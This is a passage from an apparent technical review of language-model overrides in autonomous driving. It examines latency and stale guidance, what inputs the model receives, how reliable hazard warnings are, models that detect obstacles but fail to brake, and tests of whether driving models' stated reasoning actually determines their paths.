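Each decision started only after the previous one had taken effect, so a delay of 1 second also meant only one decision per second. The scores therefore combine the effects of late and infrequent decisions. They are more applicable to a slow model driving alone than to an override, in which the fast planner keeps reacting while the slow model computes.

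Other CARLA tests include delay in similar ways. *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) describes a platform that skips decision updates and keeps the old controls whenever the model takes longer than one simulation step, so the delay reflects the model's actual computing time. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) instead holds each old command for a chosen delay, so systems can be compared at the same delay.

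A slow model can score as well as a fast one when the simulator waits for its output. *Unifying Language-Action Understanding and Generation for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports two variants of a driving model called LinkVLA. One takes 361 milliseconds per path and scores 90.66 on Bench2Drive, and the other takes 48 milliseconds and scores 91.01. If delay hurt LinkVLA as much as it hurt SWIFT, the slower variant would lose about 21 points and the faster one about 2, based on a straight-line estimate between the values in the table. The real losses could differ because LinkVLA is a different system, and the published scores don't show them.

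Delay can have an even larger effect on overrides. AutoAgent0 raised the driving score of SparseDriveV2, a learned planner, by 16.3 points on Fail2Drive's unfamiliar routes. In the timed runs, the simulator paused for a median of 4.18 seconds while the language model chose a recovery manoeuvre. A real car at 50 km/h would have travelled 58 metres in that time. The results therefore show that the model's choices are useful if they arrive instantly or if the car is already standing still. The paper acknowledges that its safety gains don't demonstrate protection during a real delay of that length.

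Pausing the simulator during each call to the language model also distorts comparisons between gates. Because no driving time passes during the call, a gate that recognises a hazard at the last moment can score as well as one that recognises it three seconds earlier.

### Reusing old guidance

The simplest way to keep a slow model from holding up the car is to let the planner keep driving on the latest guidance. Suppose the system calls the model every T seconds and each call takes L seconds. Guidance based on an image from time 0 arrives at time L, and the planner uses it until the next guidance arrives at time T + L, so the guidance can be up to T + L seconds old. With a call every second and a delay of 0.8 seconds, it can be 1.8 seconds old. At 50 km/h, the car travels 25 metres in that time, and an oncoming car at the same speed is 50 metres closer than in the model's image.

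Some guidance stays useful longer than the rest. "The lane ahead is blocked" may remain true for hours, while "the opposite lane is clear" can become false within a second. A planned path becomes wrong as soon as the car moves, unless the software adjusts it. If the model planned a swerve 30 metres ahead and the car has since covered 25, the swerve must now begin in 5 metres. The software can make this correction because it measures the car's own movement, but it can't correct for an oncoming van that was not in the image the model used.

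Ramabadran and colleagues ran into this problem while developing DrivingBench. In an early version, the models submitted paths, and the software once rejected a valid turn because the car had moved 2.4 metres while the model was planning. Shifting each path to the car's current position stopped such rejections but hid the delay from the model. The final version reports the age of each image and gives every command a time limit.

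An override could use a similar time limit and return control to the planner when the guidance becomes too old. This works for a suggestion to pass the fallen tree but is dangerous for a warning. If the model outputs "stop" because the planner has missed the tree, dropping the warning after two seconds would send the car towards the trunk again, so a warning should stay in force until newer evidence contradicts it.

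SWIFT addresses stale guidance by training its slow model to anticipate the future. If the planner may use an output for up to T + L seconds, the model must learn to anticipate at least that far ahead. On Bench2Drive, the slow model starts an update every second and takes 0.94 seconds to finish it, so Wang, Yang and colleagues trained it to anticipate 2 seconds ahead. In a NAVSIM test with information 1.5 seconds old, this version scored 90.9, compared with 89.2 for a version trained to anticipate only 1 second ahead.

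Giving SWIFT's fast planner current camera images matters even more. When it had them, the NAVSIM score stayed at 90.9 even if the slow model's information was 1.5 seconds old. Without those images, the same delay lowered the score from 90.8 to 87.8. On Bench2Drive, removing the current images cut the emergency braking score from 88.33% to 61.67%. These results suggest that a planner tolerates old guidance much better when it also receives current images, but they may not apply to a language model's instructions, because SWIFT's slow model passes on internal features that describe the whole scene.

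A planner can also be trained on guidance with varying delays. *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (2026) describes a driving model whose fast part was trained with random delays in the slow part's output. In a test with no delay, its average error per path point was 0.031 metres, against 0.037 for a version trained without delay. This shows only that training with delays did no harm when the guidance was fresh.

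### Computing ahead: ETA

ETA, from Hamdan and colleagues, combines forecasting with fresh images. Its large model is an image encoder with no text output. For each decision, the system does the following:

1. The large model processes an image from half a second earlier.
2. A forecasting network uses the resulting features, the car's speed and its planned action to predict what the large model's features would be now.
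3. A small model processes the current image.
4. An action network combines the predicted features with the small model's and outputs the path.

During training, the forecasting network learns from the difference between its forecast and the features the large model produces for the current image. On the road, the large model finishes before the decision is due, so only the small model and the lighter steps still have to run.

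This cut the delay from 102 to 50 milliseconds. The Bench2Drive driving score fell to 69.53, from 74.33 when the large model worked directly on the current image. The skills that declined most were responding to traffic signs, which fell from 59.43 to 43.64, and merging. The small model alone scored 61.30, so the large model still added about 8 points despite working on an old image.

Old features helped only because the system learned to update them. When Hamdan and colleagues removed the training for the forecast, the score dropped to 54.92, below that of the small model alone. This is direct evidence that stale guidance can be worse than none, although it comes from a single training run. Without the small model, the overall score fell to 42.49 and the score for emergency braking fell from 60.13 to 16.36. In one example, this version drove into the car ahead when it braked suddenly, because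 the earlier image contained no sign that it would brake.

Bench2Drive's rules make it hard to tell whether ETA gains more by answering 52 milliseconds sooner than it loses by using old images. The simulator waited for both versions to answer, so the score includes only the loss. SWIFT lost 4.7 points from a delay of 100 milliseconds, about as much as ETA lost by computing ahead. If ETA's original version is similarly sensitive to delay, the faster version may be no better overall.

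Forecasting half a second ahead is also much easier than forecasting far enough ahead to cover a slow language model's delay. With a delay of 4.9 seconds, the system would have to predict how every nearby driver and pedestrian will move during that time.

### Keeping safe options open: AESOP

Sinha and colleagues take a different approach in AESOP, which changes how the vehicle moves while it waits. They developed it mainly for drones, and it has three parts:

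1. **A quick check.** A small language model with 110 million parameters converts a description of the scene into a vector and compares it with stored vectors from ordinary operation. If nothing in the store is similar enough, the system raises an alarm. The conversion takes 0.028 seconds on an Orin computer.
2. **Slow reasoning.** The alarm triggers a call to a large language model, which decides whether the vehicle should continue or carry out one of several recovery manoeuvres, such as landing in a field.
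3. **Planning for every answer.** While the model reasons, a controller plans a path to each recovery area. All these paths must begin with the same movements for K time steps, where K is the longest delay the designers expect. Whichever manoeuvre the model chooses, the vehicle can still carry it out.

The third part usually makes the vehicle slow down, because a fast vehicle soon loses options. In all 500 simulated drone flights, the drone reached the area the model had chosen. A planner that prepared recovery paths but ignored the model's delay succeeded in 23% of flights, and one that began planning only after it recognised the danger succeeded in 15%. These figures don't measure whether the model chose the right area.

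Sinha and colleagues also prove that the vehicle will reach the chosen area within a fixed time without breaking its safety constraints. The proof requires that at least one recovery path exists at the start, that the vehicle moves as the controller predicts, and that the answer arrives within K steps. The last condition is hard to meet. The simulation allowed 1.5 seconds for an answer, but on the hardware, GPT-3.5 took 3.1 seconds on average to answer with reasoning, and GPT-4 took much longer. Recent models are also too slow, judging by AutoAgent0's median of more than 4 seconds for GPT-6 Astra. Designers can choose a larger K, but the vehicle must then move more slowly or keep further from any hazard.

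A car could apply the same idea to the hazard at 60 metres. Suppose a quick check raises an alarm after 0.1 seconds, when the car has covered 1.4 metres at 50 km/h. The car then brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, while it waits 4.9 seconds for the language model. In that time, it covers another 44 metres and slows to 15 km/h. If the answer is "stop", the car brakes hard and stops within another 1.4 metres, 13 metres short of the hazard. Without the early braking, it would have hit the hazard before the answer arrived.

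In this example, gentle braking alone prevents the crash, because it would stop the car after 48 metres even if the language model never answered. The model helps by recognising a false alarm, so that the car can speed up again without coming to a halt. A delay of several seconds is acceptable for that task, because a late answer makes the trip longer but no less safe.

This arrangement depends on the quick check. Sinha and colleagues set the alarm threshold so that about 5% of ordinary observations exceed it. At 20 checks per second, that averages one alarm per second, although alarms would tend to cluster on neighbouring images. A car that slowed down for each alarm would hardly ever reach 50 km/h. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more hazards, and the car would neither slow down nor call the model for the hazards it missed.

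## What does the language model see of the road?

An override can help in a long-tail case only if the language model's input contains evidence of that case. Overrides use four main kinds of input: a text list of objects and speeds, the planner's internal map features, camera images, or a scene graph. A scene graph lists the objects in a scene with their positions or their relations to each other, such as "car 3 is in the left lane".

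| Input | What it leaves out | Cost in time | Can it reveal an object that the planner's perception missed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text list | Appearance, gestures and anything without a category | Low if the list is short | Only indirectly, through the movements of listed road users |
| Map features | The same, and people cannot read them | Low, because the planner computes them anyway | Only indirectly |
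| Camera images | Accurate distances and speeds | High | Yes |
| Scene graph | Depends on the design, but often speeds or traffic lights | Quick to read but slow for a model to write | Only if a separate system builds it from sensor data |

### What each input leaves out

A text list contains only what its designers decided to record. Tang and colleagues, who built VLMPlanner, note that object lists and maps can omit things such as large puddles, cyclists' hand signals, and tidal lanes, whose direction changes with the time of day. A cyclist signalling a left turn might appear in the list only as "bicycle, 12 metres ahead, 4 metres per second".

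More detail makes the list slower to read. In *GraphPilot*, Schmidt, Enzweiler and Valada (2025) wrote out scene graphs as text in several formats. A full graph in JSON took 2,905 tokens on average, while a compact version with only the road users took 69. At the reading speed that Tian and colleagues measured for their small model on an in-car chip, the full graph would take about 0.6 seconds to read and the compact one about 0.015.

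The extra detail did not improve the driving either. Schmidt and colleagues gave the graphs to LMDrive, a complete driving model that also receives camera and laser data. Averaged over all formats and prompts, LMDrive scored 40.6 with the full graph and 43.0 with only the road users, compared with 42.9 without a graph. Graphs were more useful in training. A version that trained with graphs but drove without them scored 51.8, compared with 41.5 for one that had the same extra training without graphs.

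These graphs came from the simulator's own records, so they never missed an object. *From Scene Graphs to Answers* (2026) also assumes perfect perception. Neither paper's main results show how a model performs when the description is flawed. When the graph left out traffic lights, LMDrive could still detect them through its cameras, which a text-only override could not do.

AsyncDriver uses map features, which avoid long text but contain no more evidence of a missed object than a list would. *PlanAgent* (2024) combines text with a drawing of the scene from above. A drawing made from the same tracks adds no new objects, and such drawings can be hard for models to read. In *MoRAL* (2026), a model with 8 billion parameters and no special training recognised only 10.8% of the cases that called for emergency braking. The paper's trained model recognised 47.8% but tended to choose stronger reactions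 than necessary.

Camera images can show a fallen tree even if no software has a category for it. They are less reliable for judging geometry, and the general-purpose models in DrivingBench often misjudged which side of a line of cones to drive on. Tian and colleagues found that giving their vision-language model the 3D detector's measurements reduced its open-loop collision rate from 0.35% to 0.27%.

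Compressing images into fewer tokens saves little time and can make the model worse at locating objects. When Tian and colleagues cut an image from 576 tokens to 144, the time to process the prompt fell only from 708 to 647 milliseconds. The average score over several benchmarks barely changed, but the score for locating a described object in an image fell from 44.4 to 33.1.

With camera images, VLMPlanner scored 66.7 in its single-plan test with reactive traffic, compared with 64.5 for its fast planner alone. In one example, AsyncDriver hit a pedestrian who was visible in the front-left camera, while VLMPlanner waited. Tang and colleagues credit the images, but the simulator can register a collision only with a pedestrian in its records, and AsyncDriver receives its object tracks from those records. Unless AsyncDriver's limit of 20 surrounding road users excluded the pedestrian, both systems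 had their position, so the example does not show that images revealed a missed object.

In Agentic Fast-Slow Planning, Chen and colleagues generate the scene graph from a camera image but leave out speed, so the language model cannot distinguish a parked van from an oncoming one at the same place. The small model that writes the graph chose the wrong category for only 0.04% of objects, but the test images came from the same simulator as its training data and had the same 49 categories. The low error rate is therefore weak evidence of how the model would handle an unfamiliar object.

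The graph shortens the remote model's response time, but the small model in the car must first write it token by token. At the speed Tian and colleagues measured for their small model, writing even 69 tokens would take 0.9 seconds.

### A tree missing from the shared list

Suppose the car approaching the fallen tree has a detector that recognises vehicles, people and traffic cones but outputs nothing for the trunk. The language model then receives a text description in which the car's lane is clear and a van is approaching in the opposite lane. The sensible answer to that description is to continue. A larger model, or one that reasons for longer, would probably give the same answer, because the text contains no evidence of the tree.

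*Isolating Perception for Multi-View Planning under Occlusion-Induced Partial Observability* (2026) describes the same limit in a much simpler setting, where a model plans how to move blocks. Once an error enters the symbolic description, the planner cannot correct it.

A shared list can still contain an indirect clue that an object is missing from it. If a car ahead brakes and swerves into the opposite lane with nothing listed in front of it, a good language model might infer that the list is incomplete and recommend slowing down. But there is no such clue if the self-driving car is the first to reach the tree.

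A vision-language model that receives camera images directly can provide a second opinion. If the detector misses 1 in 100 unusual obstacles, the vision-language model misses 1 in 5, and their errors are independent, both will miss 1 in 500. But their errors are likely to be related, because glare or darkness affects every system that uses the same cameras. *EMPERROR* (2024) notes that a detector's errors often depend on the arrangement of the scene. If the vision-language model misses half of the obstacles that the detector misses, both will miss 1 in 200. That is still better than the detector alone, but the vision-language model responds later and adds its own false alarms.

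### When the two views disagree

Separate perception also produces conflicting positions for the same object. Suppose the vision-language model receives an image taken when the tree is 40 metres away, and estimates the distance as 35 metres. The answer arrives a second later, when the car has moved 10 metres, so the software corrects for the movement and places the tree 25 metres ahead. The detector has meanwhile found the tree at its true distance of 30 metres. The two positions are 5 metres apart, so if the software merges detections only when they are within 3 metres of each other, it records the tree as two objects.

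*Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) describes how a large position error can look like both a missed object and a false detection. Here the error is fairly harmless, because the car stops for the nearer tree. A sideways error can be worse. If the model places the trunk 3 metres too far to the right, the tree appears to be on the verge and the lane clear.

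Moving objects are harder to match. An oncoming van that is 90 metres away in the image and travelling at 10 metres per second is 70 metres away when the answer arrives. The software can subtract the 10 metres the car has moved, but it needs the van's speed to account for the other 10.

Resolving disagreements by ignoring any object that only one system reports would discard the warning about the tree exactly when the detector has missed it. A laser scan could confirm the trunk, but it would help less with hazards that have little solid shape, such as smoke or a flooded road.

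### How reliable is a hazard warning?

The model's second opinion is useful only if it can distinguish a hazard from an ordinary scene. Greer, Keskar and colleagues (2026), in *Vision and Language*, tested this with CLIP, an image-and-text model that scores how well a picture matches a phrase. For each frame, their system subtracted the score for a phrase such as "normal driving scene" from the score for a hazard phrase, and raised an alarm if the difference exceeded a threshold. They used about 200 dashcam videos with unexpected hazards and a similar amount of ordinary driving.

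The system was much better at recognising some hazards than others. Greer and colleagues measured the overlap between the alarms and the labelled hazard periods, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. It was 0.67 for low visibility, 0.53 for animals, 0.23 for road debris and 0.04 for emergency scenes. They suggest that small objects disappear when CLIP shrinks the image, and that a single frame cannot show that a light is flashing. A fallen tree would probably count as road debris, one of the weaker categories.

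With seven category prompts, the system raised an alarm in 96% of the hazard videos, but also in 66% of the ordinary ones. Requiring a general "hazard" prompt to agree with at least one category prompt reduced false alarms to 30% of ordinary videos and detection to 92% of hazard videos. These detection rates are generous because an alarm at any point in a hazard video counts as a success, so a system with frequent false alarms would often succeed by luck. Greer and colleagues also tuned the thresholds on labelled videos from the evaluation set, so the results would probably be worse on new roads.

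The wording of a prompt can also affect the score, even when the alternatives mean nearly the same thing to a person. For construction zones, changing the pair of phrases from "road work ahead" and "a road with nothing unusual" to "construction zone" and "a clear lane with no hazard" reduced the combined score for hazard and ordinary periods from 0.56 to 0.31.

*Task-Aligned Stability Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving Hazard Detection* (Richards, 2026) kept the prompts fixed and applied seven kinds of damage, at five levels of severity, to 2,000 road images. CLIP's classification changed between "hazard" and "no hazard" in 14.4% of cases on average.

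| Damage to the image | Hazard verdict disappears | Hazard verdict appears |
|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 20.1% | 4.2% |
| Gaussian blur | 13.5% | 2.7% |
| Low light | 12.0% | 3.4% |
| Fog | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| Part of the image covered | 2.5% | 15.3% |
| Average of all seven kinds | 9.6% | 4.8% |

An override cannot correct for both motion blur and a covered lens with a single threshold, because blur mostly suppresses warnings, while a covered lens would mostly create false ones. Lowering the threshold to catch more hazards in blurred images would produce even more false alarms when something covers the lens. The images had no labels for whether a hazard was present, so Richards measured consistency rather than accuracy, and some of the changed verdicts may have been corrections.

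CLIP is much simpler than the vision-language models in most overrides and does not reason about what it detects. A stronger model should recognise more hazards, but its reasoning may not prevent false alarms. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) examines false alarms on construction sites and attributes them more to misjudging danger than to misrecognising objects. A model may associate a worker and an excavator with an accident even when the image shows them safely apart. The equivalent on a road would be braking for a pedestrian standing on the pavement.

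A single accuracy figure would hide these differences. *Observe Before You Alert* (2026), which covers warnings to human drivers, scores systems jointly on how many dangers they catch, how many false alerts they issue and how early they warn. An override should also be scored on all three.

### Passing a summary of the image to the planner

Greer and colleagues also tested whether a planner could use image-and-language features without a hazard threshold. Their base planner uses camera images, the car's recent motion and the intended manoeuvre. They added embeddings (vectors that summarise the whole scene) from CLIP and from DINOv2, an image model trained without text.

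The planner became worse on the test set of rare scenes from WOD-E2E. Its rater feedback score fell from 7.34 to 6.79, and its average displacement error over five seconds rose from 3.35 to 4.34 metres. Scores also fell in the categories where one might expect general knowledge to help, such as construction zones and debris.

A likely reason, which Greer and colleagues suggest, is that these vectors describe a scene's general content but not where things are. A vector that means "there is debris on the road" does not show which lane is blocked. HERMES, by contrast, improved its planner on the same dataset by using text descriptions of the hazards and a suggested manoeuvre. But people had checked those descriptions, and the two planners differ, so the results do not isolate the benefit of text. Greer and colleagues also added both vectors together, so their test cannot show whether CLIP's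 features alone were harmful.

### Registering an obstacle without avoiding it

A model can have good information about an obstacle and still drive into it. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studies this failure in Alpamayo 1.5, an NVIDIA vision-language-action model that writes out its reasoning and then generates a path for the next 6.4 seconds.

The test used pairs of CARLA scenes that were identical except that one contained a stationary obstacle 8 to 30 metres ahead in the car's lane. When the obstacle was present, 58.1% of the generated paths passed through it. At six new sites with a different layout and appearance, the figure was 65.0%. These rates are for single planned paths, and a real car would plan again as it got closer.

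The problem persisted when the model could replan. Cercola and colleagues placed a stationary vehicle 40 metres ahead of the car in 24 computer reconstructions of real drives. The share of runs with a front collision rose by 54.2 percentage points, from about one in four to about four in five. Of the 18 scenes the model had driven without a front collision, 13 ended in one with the vehicle added. Gentle braking, at no more than 1.4 metres per second squared, would have been enough to avoid a collision at the moments they examined.

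An inserted vehicle might look unnatural, so another test used a car already in the reconstruction, which either drove on or stopped. In the 24 scenes where the model had to brake to avoid the stopped car, it slowed by about 2 metres per second compared with the run in which the car drove on, but still hit the stopped car in 13.

To find out why, they separated three possible causes:

- **The obstacle is missing from the model's internal features.** Cercola and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the visual features to tell whether an obstacle was present. Given one scene with an obstacle and one without, it ranked them correctly 99.8% of the time. Yet every obstacle scene at 8 to 12 metres still produced contact.
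- **The model cannot generate a path that stops.** They left the model's weights unchanged but adjusted its path during generation, with a penalty for going beyond a safe stopping point. When they supplied the obstacle's exact position, the contact rate fell from 58.1% to 14.5% at the original sites and from 65.0% to 6.0% at the new ones. The 13 collisions with the stopped car fell to zero.
- **The obstacle has too little influence on the path.** This explanation remains, and Cercola and colleagues call it a perception–action binding gap.

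The classifier shows that the features contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Still, together with the second test, it makes poor perception or an inability to brake an unlikely explanation. Some of the original contacts were unavoidable. All of the remaining 14.5% came from obstacles 8 metres away, where a car or truck left no room to stop.

Cercola and colleagues also removed or replaced one input at a time in ordinary recorded drives. Removing the record of the car's recent movement changed the planned distance roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras, and replacing the written reasoning changed it least. This comparison is less convincing than the matched scenes, because any driver needs to know the car's speed to predict where it will be in six seconds, and on a clear road the camera images may give no reason to change that prediction.

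The model's own features could supply much of the missing signal. At the new CARLA sites, a small network that estimated the obstacle's distance from these features cut the contact rate from 65.0% to 11.7%. The network did not carry over to the reconstructions of real drives. Even after retraining on those images, it had trouble telling a stopped car from one driving ahead normally, so it would cause unnecessary braking.

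### What changes when the pedestrian disappears

In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on real images. They erased a pedestrian from each image and checked whether six driving models changed their paths. Only three of the models, including Alpamayo 1.5, use a language model. A separate detector found the pedestrian in all the original images and 8.5% of the edited ones.

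Their main measure covers only cases where a response is needed, meaning that the path planned without the pedestrian in the image comes within 1 metre of where the pedestrian actually went. It compares that path with the one planned when the pedestrian is visible:

hazard sensitivity = (ΔA + ΔC + ΔT + tanh ΔS) / 4

Each Δ is the value with the pedestrian visible minus the value with the pedestrian erased.

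- A is 1 if the path avoids the pedestrian and 0 if it hits them.
- C is the smallest gap to the pedestrian in metres, limited to between 0 and 1.
- T is the share of the 2.5-second path that passes before the gap falls below 1 metre.
- S is the average gap in metres. The function tanh keeps its contribution between −1 and 1.

Suppose the path planned with the pedestrian hidden comes within 1 metre of them halfway through and then hits them. With the pedestrian visible, the planned path stays more than 1 metre away throughout, and the average gap is 1 metre larger. The four terms are 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.76, so the sensitivity is 0.82. If the model plans the same path in both cases, the sensitivity is 0.

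The six models scored between 0.00 and 0.10. The human drivers' recorded paths scored 0.57 when Yang and colleagues compared them with the models' paths for the edited images. The human score is only a rough reference, because a human's path differs from a model's for reasons other than the pedestrian. For example, a driver who was already going more slowly would also score well.

In a second dataset, Yang and colleagues counted how often a model clearly avoided a pedestrian on its planned path, meaning that the path moved and the average gap grew by at least half a metre each. This happened in 15 of 787 cases, or 1.9%. Most of the recorded cars had been standing still, so they also told the models that the car was moving at 4 or 8 metres per second. For models that receive successive images, those speeds may have contradicted what the images showed. But the result was similar at the recorded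 speeds alone, with one clear avoidance in 53 cases.

Making an image look like night moved every model's path at least twice as far, on average, as erasing the pedestrian did. Three models planned to drive faster in the dark, including DiffusionDrive by 37%, although slowing down would be reasonable.

### How far this carries over to an override

Cercola et al. and Yang et al. tested complete driving models, in which one system both interprets the images and produces the path. Neither group tested a language model that overrides a separate planner, so their figures don't measure how often overrides fail. In Yang et al.'s test, the three models without language also responded weakly to pedestrians. A warning could help such a planner if it can change the planner's path.

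If the warning reaches the planner as internal features, it may affect the planner as little as visual evidence affects Alpamayo 1.5. Cercola and colleagues' correction is closer to a firm stopping point, and it worked well when given exact positions. An override would have to estimate those positions using its own perception, which is subject to the errors described above.

A firm constraint does not help if the language model never recommends stopping. Cercola and colleagues also tested Senna, which is closer to the slow model in an override because it outputs driving decisions in words. It recommended slowing down or stopping in 12% of cases both with and without a stopped vehicle ahead, even though its descriptions often mentioned the vehicle. A model that writes "a fallen tree is blocking the lane" may still recommend keeping the same speed, so a test of an override has to compare the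 model's decisions with and without the tree, not just its descriptions.

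## Do the model's stated reasons explain what the car does?

A car slows down in front of the fallen tree, and its language model writes "slowing for a tree across the lane". The explanation is plausible because it fits both the scene and the action. It is faithful only if the tree made the car slow down. The model may instead have continued a slowdown that was already under way a second earlier. An engineer who trusted the explanation would conclude that the car can handle fallen trees, but it might hit the next one it approaches at a steady speed.

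A driving model's stated reasons can differ from the reasons for its planned path because of how the model is built or trained. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes designs that generate the text and the path from the same visual features, so the path does not explicitly depend on the text. Other designs feed the text to the part of the network that generates the path, but that part may still learn to rely on the camera images or the car's recent motion.

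### How to test a reason

One way to test whether the stated reasoning affects the car's path is to change only the reasoning. If the path stays the same when "a tree blocks the lane, so stop" is replaced with "the lane is clear, so continue", it did not depend on what the text meant.

The other test changes the scene. Researchers erase the tree from the camera images, as Yang and colleagues did with pedestrians, but they compare both the new text and the new path with the originals.

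| | The path changes | The path stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| The new text leaves out the tree | The stated reason may be faithful | The tree was in the explanation but did not affect the driving |
| The new text still mentions the tree | The tree affected the driving, but the text does not follow the images | Neither output responds to the tree |

Even the top-left result does not prove that the path depends on the text, because each could respond to the images independently of the other. Of the two tests, only changing the text shows whether the path depends on it.

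Checking whether the text and the path agree is easier, but agreement can mislead. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied ORION, a driving model that answers questions about the scene, its objects and the right decision before it generates a path. In simulated CARLA scenes, the speed decision in ORION's text (speed up, hold speed or slow down) matched its driving 74% to 100% of the time, depending on the scene and the distance to the hazard.

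Nguyen and colleagues then took a text that ORION had written before braking and inserted it at every step of a drive along an empty street. The distance ORION planned to travel in three seconds became shorter at 81.9% of steps, and the average change was 0.44 metres. When they shuffled the words into nonsense, the figures were 81.4% and 0.43 metres. Repeating the single word "depicts" had almost twice the effect, with an average change of 0.85 metres. The text affects ORION's path, but apparently not through its meaning. The high agreement between text and path probably arises because both respond to the same images.

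### The KAIST study: five edits and a paraphrase

A group at the South Korean university KAIST ran both tests on released driving models. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, chose four models that pass their reasoning to the path in different ways:

- AutoVLA writes several steps of reasoning, then generates the path as further tokens in the same sequence.
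- ORION passes a single planning vector from its language model to a separate path generator.
- Alpamayo R1 and Alpamayo 1.5 write one sentence that gives a decision and its cause. A path generator then uses the language model's internal state. Alpamayo 1.5 is the later version and had extra training by reinforcement learning.

For each scene, the researchers let the model write its reasoning, edited the text, and had the model generate a new path from the edited version. The images and the car's recorded motion stayed the same. They made five kinds of edit:

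- Delete: remove the text.
- Filler: replace it with dots and line breaks of the same length.
- Swap: insert the decision sentence from another scene.
- Mistake: have a language model rewrite the decision so that it is wrong, for example by exchanging left and right.
- Negate: reverse the decision with a fixed template, so that stopping for a pedestrian becomes continuing because the way is clear.

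A model's path can shift slightly after any change of wording, even one that keeps the meaning. Manalu and colleagues therefore also gave each model a paraphrase of its own reasoning and subtracted the shift this caused:

effect = D(path after the edit, original path) − D(path after the paraphrase, original path)

D is the average displacement error, used here to measure how far a path moved rather than how wrong it was. If an edit moves the path by 0.9 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3 metres, the effect of the edit is 0.6 metres. A negative value means the paraphrase moved the path further than the edit did.

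The tests used 799 scenes from the DriveLM dataset and 349 from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV, with three random seeds. The table gives the average effects in metres. The last column shows how far the path moved when the researchers blanked the cameras.

| Model and dataset | Delete | Filler | Swap | Mistake | Negate | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 2.37 |
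| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | <0.01 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 3.28 |

The paths that AutoVLA and ORION plan depend more on having some reasoning text than on what the text means. Deleting the text or replacing it with filler moved their paths by 15.65% of the camera effect on average, compared with 3.26% for the three edits that changed its meaning. Putting a wrong decision in the text affected ORION's path no more than paraphrasing the text did.

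All three changes to the meaning of Alpamayo 1.5's stated reasons changed its path, and the largest effect was 19.46% of the effect of blanking the cameras. But Alpamayo R1 responded strongly only to the "mistake" edit. Alpamayo 1.5's extra reinforcement learning may explain the difference, although Nguyen and colleagues note that the model also has a stronger base model and more training data.

The figure of 19.46% is hard to interpret because nobody knows what a faithful model would score. Blanking the cameras hides the whole road, so even a perfectly faithful model might move its path much less when only one sentence changes. Replacing "nudge left" with "nudge right" should move the path by only a metre or two, while replacing "stop" with "continue" should move its end by tens of metres, and the average includes both kinds of change. D also omits direction, so a path that moved the wrong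 way would count as a response.

A weak response to inserted text is not necessarily a fault. If the images clearly show a truck on the left and the text puts it on the right, a safe model should mostly ignore the text.

The comparison between deleting the text and changing its meaning is also uneven, because the changes of meaning affected only part of the text. For AutoVLA, they affected only the part that justifies the action, and for ORION, only the justification after the recommended action. The unchanged text may have kept both models' paths steady.

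### Stated left, driven right

Manalu and colleagues also checked, without editing the text, whether the path ended on the side the model had named. They counted only scenes where the model had committed to left or right.

| Model and dataset | Path matched the stated side | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 93% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | 89% |
| Alpamayo R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 49% |
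| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 46% |

A coin flip would match about half the time, so Alpamayo's stated direction was almost useless for predicting where its path ended. The median end points of Alpamayo 1.5's "left" and "right" paths were only 0.01 metres apart, compared with 7.06 metres for AutoVLA on DriveLM.

AutoVLA's paths therefore match its text well, even though changing the text's meaning barely changes the paths. One likely explanation is that AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, which both the text and the path can follow. As with ORION, the two can then agree without the text influencing the path.

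The low figure for Alpamayo 1.5 may be partly due to how it was measured. Many of its sentences appear to describe small sideways movements around an obstacle, whereas a gap of 7 metres suggests that AutoVLA was often turning at junctions. A car that moves slightly left to pass a truck on a road that bends right can still end up to the right of where it started. The text can also shift the path slightly without determining which side it ends on, so the mismatch is compatible with the editing test.

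### Removing an object from the scene

For the second test, Manalu and colleagues took the object in a model's stated reason, such as a stopped truck, and erased it from every camera image. They compared three image-editing methods and used the one that human raters judged most realistic, partly because it also removes shadows and reflections. This produced 157 cases for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for Alpamayo R1 and 104 for AutoVLA. The test did not include ORION.

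The new text consistently left out the erased object, which is good evidence that the models' descriptions follow the images. The planned paths followed the changes less reliably. In one example, Alpamayo 1.5 had planned to nudge right because a stopped truck blocked the left of the lane. With the truck erased, it wrote that it would nudge left because a vehicle was entering from the right, but its path hardly changed. Manalu and colleagues inspected the cases by hand and do not report how often the text and path disagreed.

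In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to insert fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists into 66 recorded scenes, and Gemini judged the models' outputs. Alpamayo 1.5's text responded properly to the hazard in 16.9% of cases and its path in 15.4%. In 4.6% of cases, or about three scenes, both responded properly and the text gave the hazard as the reason for the manoeuvre. If the text and the path had responded independently, both would have been right in 2.6% of cases, or about two scenes. The test is too small to distinguish between those figures, and none of the models had trained on generated images. But the results give little sign that a correct reason leads to a correct path.

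### DriveMind: training with and without reasoning

In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained several versions of the same model to test whether learning to reason made it a better driver. Editing the text of a finished model cannot show this. They built a dataset, DriveMind, from about 50,000 nuPlan scenes. GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning for each scene, given accurate scene data and the path the human driver then took.

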